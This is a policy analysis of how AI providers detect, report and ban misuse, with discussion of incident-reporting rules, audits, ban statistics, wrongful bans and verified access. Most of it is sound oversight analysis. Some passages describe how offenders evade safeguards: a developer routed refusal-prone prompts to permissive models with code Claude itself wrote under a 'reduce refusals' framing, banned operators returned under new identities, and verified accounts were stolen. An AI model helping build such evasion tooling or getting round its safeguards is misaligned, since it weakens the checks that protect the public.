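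A near miss is hard to define for AI misuse. If it meant any conversation that a classifier flagged, the illustrative provider with a billion conversations would file about a million reports, nearly all about innocent users. By comparison, NASA received about 106,000 aviation reports in 2023. A more useful definition would cover cases in which a safeguard failed and the model gave seriously dangerous help, even if no harm followed.

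Gomez and colleagues propose three events that should trigger an immediate alert, even if nobody has been hurt: a model helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; somebody steals a model's parameters; or the developer loses control of a model. They compare this with international health rules, under which a country must report even a single case of smallpox. An early alert makes sense when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the cause and the effect.

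They tested their full set of criteria on ten incidents. The 2025 Chinese espionage campaign qualified for an immediate alert, but the Tumbler Ridge case was excluded because they judged that ChatGPT had not contributed to the danger, even though someone might have noticed the danger there. The test was small, and the same team designed and applied the criteria. Still, it suggests that rules based on what a model did can miss warnings that a user may cause harm later.

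Everyday fraud needs a different reporting trigger, because no single case is severe. Banks monitor their fraud losses and raise an alarm when the losses exceed an agreed level. Gomez and colleagues suggest something similar for continuing harms from AI. For example, a provider that normally bans 200 accounts a month for dating fraud might have to report if the figure reached 600. The increase could come from a better classifier, so the report would need to list changes in detection. Providers would have to use the same definition of dating fraud, because otherwise each could choose a baseline that it rarely exceeds.

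### One recipient or several?

If all reports go to a single recipient, a company doesn't have to send different forms to several offices during an emergency, and related cases are easier to connect. At the FAA, warning signs of a midair collision near Reagan National built up in several databases, but no one addressed the wider danger.

Sending reports to several agencies can bring in more expertise, since health agencies know more about biological threats and financial regulators know more about fraud. Bommasani and colleagues favour sharing reports with agencies that have the relevant expertise and powers, but warn that too many separate reporting processes will tire people out. One office could instead receive every report and pass it to the right specialists, much as NCMEC does for child sexual abuse material. That office would attract hackers because it would hold sensitive information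 from many companies, so Gekker and colleagues propose strong security for its systems.

Recipients in different countries could combine their data more easily if they used the same form. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria in February 2025. Sidhu and colleagues compare it with a European Commission template and a proposal from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology:

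| | OECD | Commission template | Georgetown proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI system | How people were using it, how independently it acted, and whether several systems were involved | Product and version numbers | Detailed technical documents |
| The cause | Categories that include intentional misuse, overreliance and human error | Open questions, with a fuller answer later | Detailed categories from the start |
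| The people affected | Groups such as children, businesses and trade unions | Mainly users | – |

The OECD's form suits misuse better than the Commission's template because a reporter can select intentional misuse as a cause. The Commission's template includes the question "What went wrong with the system?", which is hard to answer if the system produced exactly the letters a fraudster requested.

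The OECD also defines an incident more broadly than EU law does. Harm to property or health doesn't have to be "serious", and disruption of critical infrastructure doesn't have to be irreversible. The hospital's four-day computer outage and the dating fraud would both count. A near miss would not, because the definition requires actual harm. The OECD framework describes incidents but doesn't oblige anyone to report them.

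### Users, researchers and staff

Reports from people outside an AI provider reduce its control over what the authorities learn. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The study covered service faults rather than misuse, but automated checks probably also miss many frauds that a victim would notice. Victims may not have the technical knowledge to say what part AI played, so they should be able to describe what happened on a public form and leave the technical questions to investigators.

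Independent researchers can find weaknesses before criminals exploit them, but companies' terms of service often forbid the necessary tests. A researcher who gets past a safeguard to report the flaw risks a ban or a lawsuit. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter calling for a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to punish research done in good faith. Bommasani and colleagues support the idea, which already exists in cybersecurity.

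One jailbreak often works on several companies' models, so a researcher who tells only one developer may leave the others exposed. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws and a shared system for sending each report to every developer it affects. A safe harbour protecting researchers from legal action would need clear conditions, since an attacker could also claim to be doing research. Because researchers can't read other users' conversations, they can report that a safeguard is weak but not who has exploited it.

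Employees can see those conversations, or know colleagues who can. The EU's AI Office runs an encrypted online tool where they can anonymously report breaches of the AI Act and answer follow-up questions. Since August 2026, EU law has protected people who report such breaches from retaliation.

Whistleblower protection could help if managers knowingly ignored a reportable incident, but it would not have solved the problem in the Tumbler Ridge case, because OpenAI's silence after the ban would not have broken the AI Act's reporting duty even if the case had happened in the EU. Bommasani and colleagues note that many whistleblower laws cover only violations of the law, and suggest that lawmakers consider protecting reports of a wider range of dangerous conduct. They also raise the question of whether to protect contractors. If a provider hires contractors to review flagged conversations, a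 law that protects only employees could leave out the people who see the most misuse.

Technical anonymity has limits. If only a dozen people knew about a case, managers might guess who had reported it. An anonymous tool also can't reveal misuse that nobody at the company has recognised.

### Audits and inspection

An audit can find missed reports without anyone having to come forward. The auditor could take a random sample of cases that the provider investigated and closed without a report, and check each decision. If the provider should have reported 1% of those cases, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one missed report. To find rarer mistakes, the auditor would need to take a larger sample or focus on the most serious categories.

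Because the sample would contain only cases that the provider had noticed, auditors would also have to examine some conversations that the filters had passed. They could not review text that the provider had deleted or never stored. Reading private conversations would create its own risks, so the auditors would need strict confidentiality rules and, where possible, copies without names.

Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked protocols for auditing AI companies' security seventh in importance. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits. The proposal mainly concerns whether a company can protect its systems, so a company could pass such an audit and still handle misuse reports badly.

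The AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and evaluate a model directly. Testing a model can reveal what help it would give a criminal, but not how many criminals the provider has found and quietly banned. To learn that, the Commission would have to ask for records of closed cases. A legal right also lets the authority choose the period and the questions. In a voluntary audit the company can set them, as OpenAI did when METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack.

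### What public incident databases can count

Public databases collect cases without waiting for a provider to report them. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from anyone and includes events that nearly caused harm. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses machine learning to find incidents in news reports. Such databases gather details that might otherwise be scattered across old news stories, and let researchers compare cases from different companies. Some researchers have used them to check which real harms developers failed to anticipate. The AI Incident Database lists OpenAI's decision not to report the Tumbler Ridge user, a decision that no incident-reporting law covered.

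The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%, according to Schwab and colleagues. They treat the figures as a sign that incidents are rising but warn that the picture is incomplete. The count can also rise because journalists have become more interested in AI or volunteers have submitted more stories, which the database encourages with a leaderboard. If there were 10,000 AI-assisted frauds every year, and the share that reached the news rose from 1% to 2%, the number of entries would double from 100 to 200 with no change in fraud.

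Entries also vary in how much they cover. One entry covers the whole wave of fake sexual images that people made with Grok, while four entries cover the Russian influence campaigns that Gomez and colleagues treated as a single cluster. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on how to analyse AI incident data or compare it over time.

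News-based databases miss most of what providers detect. OpenAI alone sent NCMEC more than 126,000 reports in six months, and few of those cases would become news stories. A successful fraud is especially likely to go unrecorded, because the victim may be ashamed to talk about it.

Measuring how common something is requires a representative sample. According to GAO, NASA once tried to get reliable estimates of aviation risks and trends by surveying pilots instead of relying on whoever chose to file a report. Sampling AI conversations at random would be much less efficient. If one in 100,000 involved serious misuse, reviewers would have to examine a million to find about ten. A survey of the public, like government crime surveys, could find far more victims of fraud, but few of them would know whether the fraudster had used AI.

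## Does monitoring and reporting reduce harm, and what does it cost users?

Providers publish how many accounts they ban, but not how much harm the bans prevent. A provider could offer evidence that it reduced harm by showing that it had stopped an attack before it did damage, warned victims in time, slowed offenders down, or learned something that improved other people's defences. In each case, somebody would also have to estimate what would have happened if the provider had not acted, which is much harder than showing that an account broke the rules.

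### Evidence of benefit

The evidence is weakest for attacks stopped in advance. Most of the hacking operations Anthropic described in September 2026 already had victims. One French-speaking hacktivist, for example, targeted 42 organisations, including political parties and media outlets, and broke into at least 14 of them. Google thinks finding one AI-built attack tool may have prevented a large attack, but nobody can check what the attackers would have done with it.

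Influence campaigns are easier to catch early because operators often write their material with a model before posting it. Anthropic removed the account behind about 70 fake news websites, which it traced to a French advertising agency, before the sites had built a real audience. By then they had published at least 8,913 articles, and Anthropic finds that such campaigns often fail to reach an audience anyway. In June 2026, OpenAI described a group of fake X accounts that the platform appeared to have suspended on its own. This supports OpenAI's view that the accounts were fake, but also suggests that X could stop them without OpenAI's help.

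Arrests are a more concrete result. In July 2026, xAI sued a Grok user and told the court that it had suspended 52,222 accounts that year and sent 73,604 reports to NCMEC. Those reports had led to at least 244 arrests, or about one for every 300 reports, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026). The ratio could understate the benefit, because several reports may concern one person and investigations can take months. But the figures are xAI's own, and the company had a reason to appear vigilant, because it was trying to place responsibility for the images on the user, according to The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible for what Grok makes*.

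A separate lawsuit against the same company, since renamed SpaceXAI, suggests that a report can reach the police very late. The lawsuit alleges that a man used Grok to make about 7,000 sexually explicit images of his stepdaughter (Michigan Public, 2026) and that only one of his prompts triggered the report that alerted the police (Ars Technica, *Lawsuit*).

Providers rarely say whether they warned victims. Anthropic contacted victims of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates to help them repair the damage, but did not say how many it reached. In the dating-app case, Anthropic found that AI personas had talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. It told Apple, Google and other AI companies what it had found, but did not mention trying to warn those people. Authorities can also warn the public. The FBI alert about fake law firms that OpenAI cited dates from August 2025, six months before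 OpenAI published its own account of the scam.

There is better evidence that safeguards slow some people down. In May 2026, Anthropic discovered that a researcher in a country where it does not offer Claude was planning risky experiments on bird flu. Its classifiers blocked this kind of work on stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest. Anthropic judged that these gave mostly clerical help, but the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with them over several weeks, and nobody outside the company has published a check of that judgment.

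Investigations can also improve defences. After a tip from the research group All Eyes on Wagner, Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic and then built automated checks for similar behaviour. It also recently introduced classifiers for explosives and weapons development. Anthropic published technical traces of several hacking groups, but gave no example of an organisation that had used them to find an intruder.

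Outsiders have therefore confirmed that some of these operations took place, but much less about whether a provider's response reduced the harm.

### What ban counts measure

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). In the next six months it banned 11.4 million, nearly eight times as many, according to the July edition of its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026). The table also includes the totals Anthropic published in February 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and August 2025 (Anthropic, 2025).

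| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic does not explain the jump in 2026. The increase almost certainly does not mean that eight times as many people were committing crimes with Claude. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says the company also bans people for opening an account in an unsupported country or breaking its terms of service. In August 2025, Anthropic's description of the count mentioned only violations of the Usage Policy, whereas the January 2026 edition added the terms of service and the rules on supported regions. This makes older totals hard to compare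 with newer ones, but it can't explain the latest jump, because the July 2026 edition uses the same wording as January's.

Networks of fraudulent accounts could explain a large share of the bans. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a single proxy network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. Five hundred networks of that size would produce ten million bans, so there could be far fewer offenders than banned accounts.

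A high number of account bans doesn't show that a provider is succeeding. A provider that permanently stops a fraudster with one ban records one, while a provider that bans the same fraudster again after each of 20 returns records 21, even though the first 20 failed. A provider could also improve its enforcement and record fewer bans by blocking fake sign-ups before they become accounts.

Most bans also involve much less investigation than the published cases. Anthropic's study of hacking covered only 832 accounts during a year when the company banned well over a million.

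Other companies' figures are not comparable with Anthropic's. xAI's 52,222 suspensions are less than half of 1% of Anthropic's latest total, but this does not show that people abuse Grok less than Claude. OpenAI's transparency page gives no worldwide total of bans or appeals. The company publishes separate figures for the EU, but its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that these count warnings as suspensions. They may also include several actions against one piece of content.

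### Do banned offenders come back?

The main argument against bans is that determined offenders open new accounts. Anthropic found that the operator of the covert service for life scientists was back on Claude within days of a ban, and within weeks was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. A Russian influence operation also returned after OpenAI had acted against it, and asked ChatGPT for video prompts that it apparently meant to use with other models.

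How much a ban achieves depends on how quickly an offender returns and how quickly the provider notices them. If an offender is active for *a* days before each ban and needs *b* days to return, bans keep them off the service for *b* / (*a* + *b*) of the time. Someone who goes unnoticed for 30 days and returns after three is off the service 9% of the time. If the provider recognised them within three days of each return, they would be off it half the time. Recognising people who return may therefore matter more than banning additional accounts.

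Offenders can also switch to another company's model. The life-science service's developer built a system that identified prompts Claude would refuse and sent them to more permissive models. Anthropic found a test in the developer's software that failed if one of these prompts reached Claude. Claude had written much of the code because the developer described the task as reducing unnecessary refusals. In another case, OpenAI said that ChatGPT refused to help plan the smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, but that the user's later reports suggested Chinese law enforcement had launched it anyway.

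Open-weight models and other local software are even harder to control, because no provider has a record of their use. People who have such software lose only one of several tools when a provider bans them. Anthropic banned a group in northern Yemen that had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, but by then the group had built an offline simulation toolkit that did not need Claude. A Chinese defence researcher was already running a model on an internal network alongside Claude.

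Defenders of bans accept that many offenders return, but argue that returning takes time and money. They have to find new identities, payment cards and proxies, and may lose access in the middle of an operation. If the provider also warns other companies, as Anthropic did in the dating-app case, offenders also risk losing access to other models they use.

Criminals' behaviour gives this reply some support. They steal API keys and buy access through illegal resellers, which would make little sense if a free local model served them equally well. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time. The bird-flu researcher kept using weak Claude models for weeks instead of moving to something less restricted, though the reason is unknown.

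The evidence partly supports the defenders' argument. Bans alone rarely seem to end a well-funded operation, but combined with filters they can delay it or keep it away from the strongest models. This benefit will shrink if open-weight models catch up. Bans may work better against amateurs, who have fewer ways to return, but the published cases can't show this because companies choose notable ones to publish. A provider also can't easily tell whether an offender gave up or moved to a competitor.

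### Wrongful bans

Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to 11%. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them.

The number of wrongful bans is unknown because about 96% of banned accounts did not appeal. If all bans were wrong at the same rate as those appealed, 11%, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. That estimate is probably far too high, because innocent users have more reason to appeal than someone running thousands of fake accounts. But the 42,000 bans overturned on appeal could be too low a count, since some innocent people don't appeal and reviewers can wrongly reject appeals.

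Social media companies reverse more of the decisions that users appeal. According to the European Commission, users in the EU have appealed 165 million decisions through the companies' own procedures, and the companies reversed 30% of them. Many of these decisions concerned individual posts, so they are only loosely comparable to account bans. Still, a low reversal rate does not prove that a company's decisions are accurate, because a company that rejects nearly every appeal regardless of merit will also have a low rate.

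A user can lose far more from a ban than from a deleted post. In a July 2026 forum post titled *Account Deactivated*, a subscriber of more than three years describes losing over 30 custom versions of ChatGPT and 15 agents, many of them for work. The subscriber says OpenAI rejected an appeal without explanation. This is one person's version of events, and OpenAI may have had good reasons that it did not disclose. But if the ban was a mistake, the lack of explanation made it hard to contest. Anthropic lets banned consumer users log in to export their data, which reduces the loss.

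In a report on 2024, OpenAI said that a person reviewed appeals against account closures. That is better than a fully automated appeal, but the reviewer still works for the company that closed the account.

Some social media users can appeal to an independent body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists six services whose decisions people in the EU can challenge through the centre, including Facebook and TikTok, but no chatbots. The centre has found that companies rarely supply the content it needs to review an account suspension. An outside body reviewing chatbot bans would face the same problem, and would often need to read private conversations.

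The European Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act in 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA*. OpenAI must therefore assess risks, including those to fundamental rights, and the Commission can investigate how the service works. These assessments and investigations could show whether certain groups lose access unfairly, but they do not give every banned user an outside appeal.

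### Researchers who look like attackers

Google DeepMind's tests showed that security researchers are especially likely to trigger filters. Its probe had a 6.7% false-alarm rate on harmless questions. If that risk applied independently to each question, a researcher who asked 50 of them would have about a 97% chance of at least one false alarm. A single flag rarely leads to a ban, but repeated flags can interrupt work or attract closer monitoring. Anthropic and OpenAI don't break down their bans by profession, so their published totals can't show how many security researchers they ban.

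Biologists have a similar problem. Anthropic restricts a wide range of biology requests on Claude Fable 5 because the same knowledge can help make either a vaccine or a weapon. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found roughly 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic had other grounds for banning users in unsupported countries, but its search shows that people with suspicious affiliations can often be doing harmless work.

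### Do people censor themselves?

Self-censorship is difficult to measure, since a question that nobody asks leaves no trace in a company's logs.

In 2016, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney looked for the effect on Wikipedia by comparing visits to 48 articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance. Visits fell by about 20%. Reading the articles was legal, so Penney concluded that fear of surveillance had discouraged people. The timing supports this, though other changes in the news could have contributed.

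People may react differently to a chatbot company than to a government. Penney's result makes self-censorship plausible, but we can't infer from it how common self-censorship is among ChatGPT or Claude users.

Providers could investigate whether monitoring and reporting stop people from asking for help. Anthropic could use Clio to count conversations about legal but sensitive subjects before and after a widely reported arrest. It would need to compare them with conversations about unrelated subjects, in case overall use changed at the same time. Providers could also survey users about what they had decided not to type. The two companies' transparency pages contain no such figures, although Anthropic's shows how many accounts it banned.

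### Verified access

Providers can reduce these burdens on users by considering who is asking as well as what they ask. In a verified-access scheme, the provider checks a person's identity, employer and reason for needing the model. It can then relax some filters for that person and keep records in case they misuse the access. Anthropic's limit on who can use Mythos 5 is one example. In 2026, the company also began asking some users to prove their identity, according to an unofficial copy of its help page, *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*.

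Verifying defenders can make filters more accurate for the remaining users. Suppose a filter flags 1,000 accounts for hacking, 100 belonging to attackers and 900 to defenders. If 800 of the defenders join a verified scheme with its own rules, the filter flags only 200 accounts, and the share belonging to attackers rises from a tenth to half. Verification may also make bans harder to evade, because a new verified identity is much harder to obtain than a new email address.

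Anthropic considers such schemes the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities, partly because its classifiers had allowed research on new toxins that could become either medicines or weapons. Tighter filters would have blocked useful drug research, and looser ones would have helped anyone with harmful plans.

However, a verified identity does not prove good intentions. The bird-flu researcher worked at a credible institution. One attacker linked to ShinyHunters claimed to have earned legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. A provider that checked only for a record of such rewards might have approved this person.

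The schemes also attract criminals. Anthropic has seen groups try to reach restricted models through trusted-access programmes and through companies that test or resell AI. A stolen verified account could be more dangerous than a stolen ordinary one, because it has weaker filters and its owner's good reputation makes the thief harder to detect.

Verification also burdens honest users. An employee of a large security company can easily prove what they do, but a student, an independent researcher or someone in an unsupported country may not be able to. Identity checks create another store of sensitive documents and remove anonymity from people who may need it, such as a researcher investigating their own government's spyware. Some of these users may not apply and instead use a weaker model that nobody monitors.
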